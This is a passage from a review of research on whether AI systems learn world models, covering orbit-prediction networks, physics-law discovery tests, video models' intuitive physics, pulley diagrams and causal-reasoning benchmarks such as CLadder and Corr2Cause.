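r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

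where r is now the position and a the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. A network that sees only the last two positions can calculate the straight line, but it has to work out the acceleration to predict the curve. A network that sees 100 positions has the option of fitting an ellipse to them and continuing along it.

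Linear probes found that each network represented the quantities one would expect:

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with a longer context also predicted the orbits better. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore have chosen the Keplerian one. This is a small counterexample to the view of Sutskever and others that accurate prediction pushes a network towards whatever produced the data, because summarizing the paths worked better here than calculating the force.

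How much the network with two positions discovered for itself is debatable. Restricting it to two positions builds in an important piece of physics, that a planet's earlier history does not matter once its position and velocity are known. Liu and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, and it is weaker than what some earlier systems needed. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network that then recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

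The simulation was also simpler than Vafa's because every planet orbited a star of the same mass. If the stars had different masses, two positions would not be enough to predict the next one, because a planet with the same position and velocity accelerates faster around a heavier star. The network learned how the pull of one star varies with distance. It could not represent a heavier sun, so, like an orrery and unlike a simulator, it could not predict how planets would move around one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces should work better in unfamiliar situations.

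### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to fine-tuning as a test because it changes the network's weights, which can damage the structure that researchers hope to detect. They propose keeping the weights fixed and training only a linear probe on the network's activations.

To compare the two methods, they repeated Vafa's orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and the same number of training sequences. It was not an exact copy. They list their training data as systems with two bodies, whereas the systems in Vafa's main experiment had up to ten planets. They fine-tuned one version on forces and probed the frozen original at one of its later layers. They then compared the predicted forces with the true ones on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data:

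| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The first two rows show that a linear probe could not get the force from the positions alone but could get a fair approximation from the network's activations, so the network had done part of the computation. Fine-tuning the whole network almost eliminated the correlation between its forces and the true ones. For Jupiter, the correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

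Internò and colleagues then examined what fine-tuning had changed. The later layers changed most, and their activations no longer resembled the original ones. Among the units that changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. They attribute these changes to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbits a star with the mass of our Sun. They suggest that the network could fit these few examples with shortcuts, without preserving what it had learned about orbits in general.

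Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained several networks to predict simulations of a supernova, and none predicted them well. A linear probe on the best frozen network barely recovered the energy of the gas, with a correlation of 0.21. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict the energy during the fine-tuning itself.

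This is a serious problem for the solar-system experiment, but it doesn't account for all of Vafa's results. The five strange formulas came from the larger experiment, in which the stars had a wide range of masses, so the lack of variety in the solar-system data cannot explain them. Fine-tuning may still have damaged the network's knowledge in that experiment for other reasons. Vafa and colleagues could also reply that people adapt networks to new tasks by fine-tuning them, so knowledge lost in the process is of limited use.

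Internò and colleagues also claim to have recovered Newton's inverse-square law from the frozen network, but their evidence is weaker than their evidence that the force can be read from the network. They list three formulas that symbolic regression fitted to the probe's output. The simplest is F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance. The one they rank highest contains the term 0.1/r², but it also needs a sine term to fit the predictions, and the inverse-square term does not include either mass.

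A correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.83 at best, also doesn't show whether the network is closer to Kepler or to Newton. In Liu's experiments, the network with 100 positions reached an R² of about 0.9 for the force, and Liu and colleagues classified it as Keplerian because it represented the ellipse much more precisely. The shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it largely determine the force, so a network that represents one will contain a good deal of information about the other. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data. Probing Internò's network for the shape of the ellipse as well would be a better test.

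The measurements in the three studies are compatible, because a network can contain an approximate force that a probe can read and still not use it after fine-tuning. Liu's and Internò's probes address the first of the three tests, whether the structure can be read out, while Vafa's experiments address the third, whether it carries over to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues take failure on the third test as evidence that the network lacks Newtonian mechanics, but Internò and colleagues think the knowledge was present until fine-tuning erased it.

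There is less evidence on the second test, whether the network uses the force to predict the next position. The case is strongest for Liu's network with a context of two positions, because it would be hard to predict the curve accurately without computing something equivalent to the acceleration. For the networks with long contexts, researchers would need to edit the force in the activations and check whether the predicted path bends accordingly, as they did with the discs on the Othello board.

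### Laws that no textbook contains

A language model that solves a problem about gravity may have remembered the solution, so several groups have built tests around laws that differ from those of the real world. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model has a limited number of rounds in which to run experiments in a simulated world and find its hidden force law. It receives one score for predicting new trajectories and another for explaining the law. Separate scores make it possible to detect a model that predicts the motion without understanding the force. NewtonBench, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes, has 324 such tasks from 12 areas of physics and mainly checks whether the model finds the correct equation. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes rooms in which a single law is different and a room with ordinary physics as a control.

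In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) instead gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro written observations from three worlds and asked them to work out the laws. He pre-registered the test, fixing the prompts, predictions and pass criteria before collecting the results.

In the first world, the force on an object is proportional to its speed rather than its acceleration (F = mv). A block reaches its full speed the instant someone pushes it and stops the instant they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its nature. In the third, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a weight on a spring, the temperature of a cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit. Even without friction,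 a swing of 10 centimetres shrinks to 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds.

Each trial had four stages. The model proposed rules that explained 10 to 12 observations, rewrote them precisely enough for someone else to apply, used them to predict new situations, and reviewed its own work for errors. Each stage was a new session in which the model saw only its final answers from earlier stages. The prompts used everyday language and prohibited terms such as "inertia" and "energy" so that the model could not rely on textbook physics.

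To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages, including every prediction. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to form a well-organized set without needless repetition. Each model had five attempts per world:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Universal decay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

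The totals understate how well the models did at physics. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them because its rules were badly organized. Nine of the 15 trials would have passed if judged on content alone. Gemini's failures in the F = mv world are more relevant to the question of world models, because in four of its five trials it reintroduced ordinary physics even though the observations contradicted it.

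In the world of universal decay, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, and 37 also had the right size. In the other 23, the models calculated the amount using relations from ordinary physics. Most often, they treated energy as the quantity that decays and derived everything else from it. The energy of a weight on a spring is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5% per second. But the observations showed the swing itself shrinking by 1%. The models could also describe how the spring, the cup, the top and the orbit each declined, but they had difficulty inferring that all four followed the same law, with a single rate. That inference is a small-scale version of the step from Kepler to Newton, and failure to make it was the most common reason for failing the first stage in this world.

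Zhang acknowledges that five trials per model are too few to rank the models. The grading was also difficult. Two language models judged the answers, and a human reviewed their disagreements whenever these exceeded 25%, which happened in all three worlds. The human mostly sided with the GPT judge on Aristotle's mechanics and with the Claude judge on the other two worlds. The ban on technical terms also means that a model could fail partly because of its vocabulary. For example, Claude lost marks for describing objects as "denser", which Zhang counted as introducing the concept of density.

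The results were more consistent when the models reviewed their own work. In 22 of the 30 trials where a model had made at least one error in its rules or predictions, it reported that there were none.

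## Everyday physics in video and language models

The orbit networks received each planet's position as numbers. A system that learns from video receives only pixels, so it has to pick out objects before it can learn that they persist, fall and collide. Researchers call this everyday knowledge intuitive physics. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* that infants under one year old already know that a hidden object continues to exist.

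According to *A Survey* (2025), a review of world models for robots, the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that people form their internal models of the world through what they see. He thinks machines should acquire theirs in much the same way. If so, text would be a poor substitute, since writers rarely mention that a cup stays on the table when everyone leaves the room. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, reports that AI systems often surpass people at language, coding and mathematics but struggle with physical common sense.

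### Two ways to learn from video

Most well-known video systems generate pixels. They are trained to produce a video's frames from its start or from a description of it. OpenAI called its 2024 report on the generator Sora "Video Generation Models as World Simulators". *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument behind such claims, which is that predicting the next frame requires knowing how objects move and that they fall down instead of up. The counterargument is that a generator can make realistic videos by reproducing common patterns. It also learns only from observation, without data on the effects of its own interventions, so it has difficulty telling causes from correlations.

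LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of the video instead of its pixels. When a stone hits a pond, a pixel generator has to draw every ripple, although nobody could predict their exact shapes. V-JEPA, a model from LeCun's group at Meta, avoids this by training two networks together. An encoder turns the video into a representation, a long list of numbers. A predictor receives the representation of a video with some parts masked and predicts the representation of the missing parts. Because the encoder is also trained, it can drop unpredictable details and keep predictable ones, such as the stone's path.

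### Measuring surprise

Babies cannot say whether they expect objects to persist, so psychologists test them with a method called violation of expectation. The baby watches two scenes that are identical except that one contains something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If babies look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that it surprised them.

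Garrido and colleagues adapted this test to V-JEPA. The encoder E processes the frames so far, the predictor P predicts the representation of the next ones, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from what the encoder produces when those frames arrive:

surprise = distance between P(E(past frames)) and E(next frames)

V-JEPA is right about a pair of videos if its surprise is greater for the impossible one, so guessing gives 50%. It scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. On two other test sets, it scored 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel-lab). It did at least as well as people recruited online on IntPhys's private test videos. It had no special training for any of these tests, and even a version trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance on IntPhys.

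The researchers ran the same tests on VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and on two multimodal language models (models that process images or video as well as text), Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. The comparison is not exact, because VideoMAEv2 was trained on different videos and the language models produce only text, so the researchers had to ask them which of the two videos was impossible.

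Comparing a smaller V-JEPA with untrained networks shows which concepts it learned. The untrained networks sometimes score above 50% because superficial differences between the videos reveal some answers.

| Concept and test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist (IntPhys) | 86% | 51% |
| Hidden objects persist (InfLevel-lab) | 72% | 53% |
| Objects need support (GRASP) | 98% | 58% |
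| Objects fall (GRASP) | 75% | 55% |

The smaller model had apparently learned that objects persist and, in some scenes, that they fall. But it showed no significant improvement on collisions or on the principle that solid objects cannot pass through each other, and on InfLevel-lab it showed none on gravity either. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow precise interactions.

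A newer set of videos, IntPhys 2, adds changing shadows, more natural obstructions and moving cameras. Su and colleagues report that people get 96% of these pairs right. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, got 52%, and a V-JEPA model that Garrido's group trained on 128 hours got 54%. To see whether a child's view would help, Su and colleagues also trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. That model got 50%.

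These results suggest that what V-JEPA learned does not carry over well to more complicated scenes, but the surprise measure may also contribute to the low scores. Su and colleagues found that the models' surprise rose and fell in almost the same way for the possible and the impossible video of a pair, so small random differences could decide the answer. A moving camera makes much of the picture harder to predict, which could hide the surprise at a vanished ball. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models had learned nothing about objects. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* now tracks results on IntPhys 2 and two related tests. In one, the videos in a pair differ only slightly but have opposite correct answers, so a model that reacts only to what the videos share will get one of the two wrong.

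### Generators outside their training range

A video generator is usually trained on too many videos for anyone to know whether a given scene is new to it. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulated scenes that obey classical mechanics. The generators succeeded within the range of their training data, but outside it they imitated the nearest case they had seen, which researchers call case-based behaviour.

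Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, express this as a formula. Suppose someone asks for a video with a physical quantity θ, such as the strength of gravity, and the largest value in the training data is θ_edge. A generator that copies the nearest case produces

θ̂ = min(θ, θ_edge)

so it follows the request up to the edge of its experience and then stays there. Another possibility is that unusual requests pull the generator back towards a single default value θ₀, such as gravity on Earth:

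θ̂ = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

α is 1 if the generator's output matches the request exactly and 0 if the request has no effect. A generator that had learned the law could vary gravity freely. Motamed and colleagues cite Kang's study as evidence that video models can learn specific physical laws from enough data. Both readings can be right if the "law" holds only within the range of the training data, but such a law is closer to a table of typical motions than to Newton's law.

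Khanbayov and Kurban tested three openly available video generators trained on ordinary video. In one experiment, they requested videos of a thrown ball under different strengths of gravity, from the Moon's to about Jupiter's, then calculated the gravity implied by the ball's path. In videos from two of the three generators, the ball often moved along a smooth, convincing arc, but the implied gravity depended on the seed, the random numbers from which the generator starts, and not on the gravity requested. Another generator made balls bounce with almost no loss of height, however bouncy the researchers had asked them to be, although only a quarter of its videos contained motion they could measure.

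This failure is less orderly than the one Kang's group found, but the two studies tested different things. Kang's generators were trained and tested on the same kind of simulated scene. Khanbayov and Kurban used plain drawn shapes, which look little like ordinary video, and they acknowledge that the unfamiliar style could have contributed to the failures. Their results still show why asking viewers whether a video looks right isn't enough, since a smooth fall looks natural even if the gravity is wrong.

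*Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when a scene involves several physical laws in turn, because the position and speed at the end of one event have to be the starting point for the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

### Realism and correctness

Motamed and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ to compare how real a video looks with how accurate its physics is. They filmed 66 experiments from three angles, including one with a row of dominoes and a rubber duck in the middle. A generator receives the beginning of a video, usually with a caption, and must produce the next five seconds. The caption describes the scene without revealing the outcome. Otherwise, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, it would be unclear whether the model shows an apple falling because it has captured the dynamics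 or because the prompt described the fall.

The researchers filmed each experiment twice, because the same set-up never turns out exactly the same way. A physics score of 100 means that the generated video matches the real one as closely as the second take does. The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos were the most realistic in a separate test, in which the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked it to pick out the generated one. Gemini was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with at least 74.8% for every other model.

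The eight models' scores for realism and physics were not significantly correlated, although eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. Sora's low physics score is also partly due to its tendency to add cuts and camera movements, which the test penalizes. Some other errors were clearly physical. In a scene where someone lowered a burning match into a glass of water, another generator, Runway Gen 3, added a candle that the match then lit.

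In 2026, an audit found problems with the test itself. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, judged that 69 of the 198 captions were unclear or wrong, and that 59 videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these and changed the scoring, so scores from the new version are not comparable with those from 2025. Each video now receives

score = ¼ [min(1, S/S₀) + min(1, T/T₀) + min(1, W/W₀) + min(1, E₀/E)]

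S measures how well the generated and real videos agree on where things move, T on where and when, and W on where and how much. E is the average squared difference between their pixels. The values with a zero come from comparing the two real takes. The researchers multiply the average over all videos by 100.

In April 2026, better prompts alone raised the score of Sora 2, Sora's successor, from 15.7 to 26.5, mostly by stopping unwanted camera movements. A single run in October 2025, with the old prompts, had scored 40.6. The service had evidently changed between the two dates, so each score applies to the product as it was when tested.

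The highest score so far comes from a system that doesn't leave the physics to the video generator. O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, report these results, using the public leaderboard for the other systems:

| System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| K2V with the generator Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
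| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Wan2.2-14B alone | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

The newest generators clearly do better than those Rädsch's group tested in the spring, but even the best is only about halfway to matching a second take. The score also penalizes videos that show a different but physically possible outcome, so the remaining gap is not entirely due to wrong physics. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that generators capture regularities that go along with physics, such as objects generally falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

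### Pulleys described in code

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested whether language models can work out a mechanical system from text. They chose pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines in motion. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but pulls the rope twice as far.

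The models received each diagram as code in a diagram-drawing language, not as a picture. The code lists the position of each rope and pulley. The researchers made 810 diagrams with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. They added pulleys that only redirect the rope, so that counting pulleys would not always give the right answer, and varied irrelevant features such as ceiling height. GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus estimated each diagram's mechanical advantage five times.

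The models gave the exact answer in only 23% to 26% of cases, compared with about 20% for guessing. But their estimates tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage, most clearly for GPT-4o, where the true value accounted for 42% of the variation. They also ignored the height of the ceiling and the thickness of the rope. The number of pulleys predicted their estimates best. When the researchers controlled for this and the other visible features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true advantage. The models seem to have relied mainly on the heuristic that more pulleys mean less effort. Like the ruler in the skin-cancer photographs, the number of pulleys is a useful clue that can mislead, though it is much more closely connected to the right answer.

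In a second experiment, the models were shown a working system and a random jumble of the same parts, and they picked the working one 80.7% of the time on average. But their explanations were often wrong. For one correct choice, GPT-4 gave the reason that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

The third experiment used a subtler fake, in which the parts looked properly connected but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. It tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, because the other two versions were no longer available. Their average accuracy fell to 50.8%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 55.3%, but when the researchers swapped the left and right diagrams, it did not tend to get the same pairs right again, so its small advantage over guessing was probably due to chance.

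Robertson and Wolff call the models' use of a world model brittle because the models could detect a jumble but failed when the answer depended on exactly how the parts were connected. GPT-4o also did best in the first experiment and worst in the second, where the prompt did not mention that one system was broken. Robertson and Wolff suggest that a superficial change in the task may have been enough to disrupt its performance.

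Robertson and Wolff examined the models' answers but not their activations, so the experiments don't show whether the models had a rough representation of the pulleys or only a set of cues. They also did not test people on the same code. Many people who understand pulleys would struggle to picture one from a list of coordinates, so some of the errors may come from misreading the drawing rather than misunderstanding forces. All four models are several generations old.

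### Is text enough?

The failure on connected pulleys is what we would expect if LeCun's argument is right, since a person can often see at a glance that a rope isn't attached to anything useful. But it is weak evidence for the argument because the models are old and the format was awkward. In Zhang's more recent test, GPT-5.5 consistently worked out the rules of the F = mv world from written observations.

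K2V poses a more direct challenge. Its planner, the multimodal language model Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasons in words about what will happen in a scene. It then has an image editor draw the scene at a few important moments and checks each picture. The video generator, Wan2.2, only has to fill in the motion between those moments. In a scene with a gap in a row of dominoes, the planner spent more than five minutes working out whether the falling dominoes would reach across. Wan2.2 had already trained on a vast amount of video, but this planning raised its score from 32.2 to 55.0 without further training.

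Some of the improvement has little to do with physics. Correcting the colours, for example, adds about three points. The planner also makes mistakes, and in one case it judged a visibly unbalanced stack of blocks to be stable. More importantly for LeCun's argument, Gemini learned from images as well as text, so its success doesn't show that text alone is enough to learn physics. Its success is still evidence against the idea that a system has to learn physics by predicting video.

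The first V-JEPA tests give some support to LeCun's other claim, that predicting an abstract representation works better than predicting pixels. On IntPhys 2, however, the V-JEPA models did no better than the 53% scored by a pixel-predicting model trained on the children's videos. Training on more than a million hours of video was not enough either. Su and colleagues suggest that action may be missing, because children also push and drop things and can connect what they do with what they see.

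## Answering questions about cause and effect

If the video models lack action, as Su and colleagues suggest, the problem extends beyond physics. Observation alone, however extensive, often cannot reveal what an action would do. Simple arithmetic on a hospital's records can show why.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital gave a new drug to 1,000 patients and left another 1,000 untreated. Half of the treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of the untreated ones, so the drug appears to do harm. But the doctors gave it mainly to people who were already very ill. Only 20% of the treated patients had a mild case, compared with 80% of the untreated. Separating the patients by severity reverses the picture:

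| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 180 of 200 recovered (90%) | 640 of 800 recovered (80%) |
| Severe cases | 320 of 800 recovered (40%) | 60 of 200 recovered (30%) |
| All patients | 500 of 1,000 recovered (50%) | 700 of 1,000 recovered (70%) |

The recovery rate is ten points higher with the drug in both groups. The treated patients did worse overall only because more of them were severely ill. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

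To estimate the drug's effect, imagine giving it to all 2,000 patients, half of whom have mild cases. The expected recovery rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. If nobody received it, the rate would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The drug therefore raises recovery by ten points. This calculation is called adjustment, and in Pearl's notation it is

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σₛ P(recovery | treatment, s) × P(s)

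where s is the severity. The raw rate of 50% comes from the same sum with P(s | treatment) in place of P(s). In other words, it weights the two groups by their share of the treated patients instead of their share of all patients.

Every number in the calculation comes from the table, but the table alone is not enough to decide whether to adjust. The table could be the same if the rows recorded each patient's condition a day after treatment instead of before it, and the drug had turned many mild cases into severe ones. Making patients sicker would then be part of the drug's effect, and adjusting would hide it. If the two groups were alike to begin with, the right comparison would be the unadjusted one, 50% against 70%, and the drug would be harmful.

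A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, shows the difference. In the original story, arrows run from severity to treatment and from severity to recovery, which makes severity a confounder, a common cause of both. In the other story, an arrow runs from treatment to severity instead. Both diagrams fit the table, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge, for example that the doctors assessed the patients before treating them. Adjusting for severity alone also assumes that there are no other confounders, such as age.

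Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, cite a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that data about associations alone are not enough to answer questions about interventions. The hospital's doctors can answer theirs because they combine the data with a diagram. Pearl pictures his three levels of causal question as the rungs of a ladder. Chang and Geng use the term "rung collapse" for answering a question about an intervention with evidence about associations, as someone would by simply comparing 50% with 70%.

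### Causal parrots

A language model can answer many causal questions by repeating answers that people have written down. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models can do no more than recite such answers. A model trained on text that often says aspirin relieves headaches can repeat the claim, but it might not be able to work it out from patients' records.

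Zečević and colleagues base their explanation on structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable's value from its direct causes and chance. Text about medicine contains statements about these causal relationships. They therefore define a "meta" causal model, whose variables are themselves causal facts about other models. In the data this model describes, "aspirin relieves headaches" occurs together with other facts, so a system that learns only correlations can learn it. They conjecture that whenever a language model succeeds at causal inference, it has learned such correlations between causal facts. Their experiments suggested that the language models of 2023 were weak even at repeating causal facts from their training text.

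One reply is that text also records interventions and their results. Reports of clinical trials, repair manuals and recipes describe what somebody did and what happened next. The theorem about associations applies to observations of a system that nobody has interfered with, but a medical library also contains the results of many interventions. A network that can predict the results section of a trial report has learned something about what happens when doctors give people the drug, even though it has never treated a patient, just as most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from others.

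This reply explains how a model could know the effects of many interventions. It is less helpful for a drug that nobody has tested in a trial, because someone then has to derive the effect from records like the hospital's. A model could have learned the method of adjustment too, since libraries also contain statistics textbooks. To check, researchers need questions whose answers nobody has written down.

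### CLadder and its shortcuts

Jin and colleagues created CLadder in 2023 to test how well models answer questions about cause and effect. A program picks a small causal diagram of yes-or-no variables, assigns probabilities and chooses one of ten types of question from Pearl's three levels. It then describes the problem in English and computes the correct answer, which is always yes or no. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which uses CLadder as one of its starting points, explains that a model has to extract the diagram and the question from the text before it can calculate. Some questions are about familiar things such as smoking, but others contradict common sense or use invented words, so that remembered facts are of little use.

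The first results were poor. GPT-4 got 62% right and Meta's first LLaMA model got 44%, while guessing would get about 50%. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the best method was a prompt that led the model through the steps of a causal analysis, but accuracy still fell from one of Pearl's levels to the next.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, do much better. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0%, OpenAI's o1 89.0% and o3-mini 92.2%. These scores come from only 100 questions, and overall scores depend on how many of the questions are hard. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program and found that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%.

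Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because they found that the program leaves patterns in its questions that reveal the answers. Many questions ask whether an action will increase or decrease the chance of some outcome. A model can get nearly all of these right by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking which of the two words the question contains. Some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but those after the first two make almost no difference to the answer. The rule works because of how the program builds its questions, but anyone who applied it to the overall recovery rates in the hospital would reject a useful drug.

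To see how far such patterns go, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple learner that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87%. They also fine-tuned four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder and initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 labelled examples and 94% after 16,000. The smallest improved about as fast as the largest, as one would expect if the models were learning surface patterns.

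The researchers then deleted the description of the causal diagram and the background conditions from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably seen CLadder questions in training, since copies are widespread online, and have learned their patterns. They also report that models with high scores on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar set of causal questions.

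The deletion experiment shows that a high score does not require using the diagram, but it does not show which shortcut the models take. A model could guess the missing diagram from the remaining variables and probabilities, much as a doctor who saw the hospital's table would assume that severity came before treatment. The random forest's success also does not prove that language models use the same patterns. A better test would pair questions that have the same numbers but different diagrams and therefore opposite answers, like the two versions of the hospital story, so that no rule based only on the numbers could get both right.

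### Working backwards from correlations

CLadder tests whether a system can work out the consequences of a given causal diagram. Corr2Cause, another test by Jin and colleagues, requires the system to reason about the diagram from correlations. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, sometimes with other variables held fixed, and then proposes a causal relationship. The relationship counts as valid only if it is true in every diagram that fits the list.

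Suppose that flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are uncorrelated, but both are correlated with cars failing to start. If no other variables are involved, only one causal diagram fits, in which the battery and the tank each affect whether the car starts. A chain of causes through all three, or a common cause of the battery and the tank, would make those two correlated. Now suppose that rain and accidents are correlated, but not among days when the roads are equally wet. Rain could make the roads wet and wet roads cause accidents, but the reverse chain would produce the same correlations, and so would wet roads that caused both rain and accidents. These correlations therefore don't imply that rain causes accidents, even though it does, and a model that relied on memorized causal facts would wrongly answer that they do.

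Models that researchers had fine-tuned on Corr2Cause seemed to do very well in the original tests, but they did much worse after small changes to the questions. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that rises when a model accepts valid proposals and falls when it accepts invalid ones. A version of RoBERTa fell from 94.7 to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the questions, and GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they renamed the variables.

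Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested reasoning models without fine-tuning. Their prompts described a standard method, the PC algorithm. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or when other variables are held fixed. It then looks for common effects, like the car that won't start, and draws arrows towards them. Next, it sets the direction of any link that, if pointed the other way, would create a loop or a common effect that the data rule out. Finally, the model checks whether the proposed relationship holds in all the diagrams that remain. The researchers first put the whole method into one prompt, then split the four stages into separate prompts.

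| System | F1 on Corr2Cause |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4, original test | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 |

This is a large improvement, but the best system still missed 22% of the valid proposals. The prompts also contained the method, which GPT-4 had not been given. The results therefore show that reasoning models of early 2025 could carry out a causal procedure fairly reliably when the prompt explained it, but not that they could choose the right procedure themselves.

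### Taking away the familiar words

A model might also solve causal problems using what it knows about the things they mention. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) measures this by replacing variable names with placeholders. "Smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, while the diagram, the probabilities and the correct answer stayed the same. A model that calculates from the structure should give the same answers as before.

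Fourteen open models, five small and nine large, had to answer the questions without writing out any reasoning. The CLadder questions in this table are about interventions. CRASS has multiple-choice questions about counterfactuals, and e-CARE has questions about everyday causes and effects.

| Test | Nine large models, original words | Nine large models, placeholders | Drop for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested separately |
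|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 64.2% | 57.5% | 3.2 points |
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% | 15.7 points |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% | 15.1 points |

The small models lost 7.6 points on the CLadder questions, about as much as the large ones, so size did little to reduce the dependence on familiar words. The loss was greatest on topics where people have strong causal beliefs. The small models lost 21 points on vaccines and 12 on smoking, but gained slightly on questions about water.

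The CLadder result is the most informative of the three because its questions still contain everything needed to answer them. CRASS and e-CARE don't describe a causal diagram, so the words are the only source of information about what causes what. Even a person who understood causation perfectly could not say what would have happened if somebody had dropped an X₁ on an X₂. A large drop in scores on CRASS and e-CARE shows that the models use causal knowledge, as the tests require.

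Yu and Zhou also found that placeholders made no difference to CLadder questions about associations, and they take this as evidence that placeholders do not simply make every question harder. But the small models got only 50.8% of the original association questions right, so their scores had little room to fall. The placeholders also produced some odd sentences, such as a question about whether "X₂ coffee" will make an alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou acknowledge this but argue that bad grammar cannot explain why the losses depend so much on the topic.

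Their scores are also relevant to Clarke's explanation. If recent models had mainly learned CLadder's surface patterns, they should be able to use them in a one-word answer. Yet DeepSeek-V3 and its two successors got only 60% to 65% of the original intervention questions right, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, got 92% in *CRAwDAD*'s sample. The two samples contain different questions, but the size of the gap suggests that much of reasoning models' success comes from working through the steps. They could still be working through the steps without using the diagram.

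### Undoing a change

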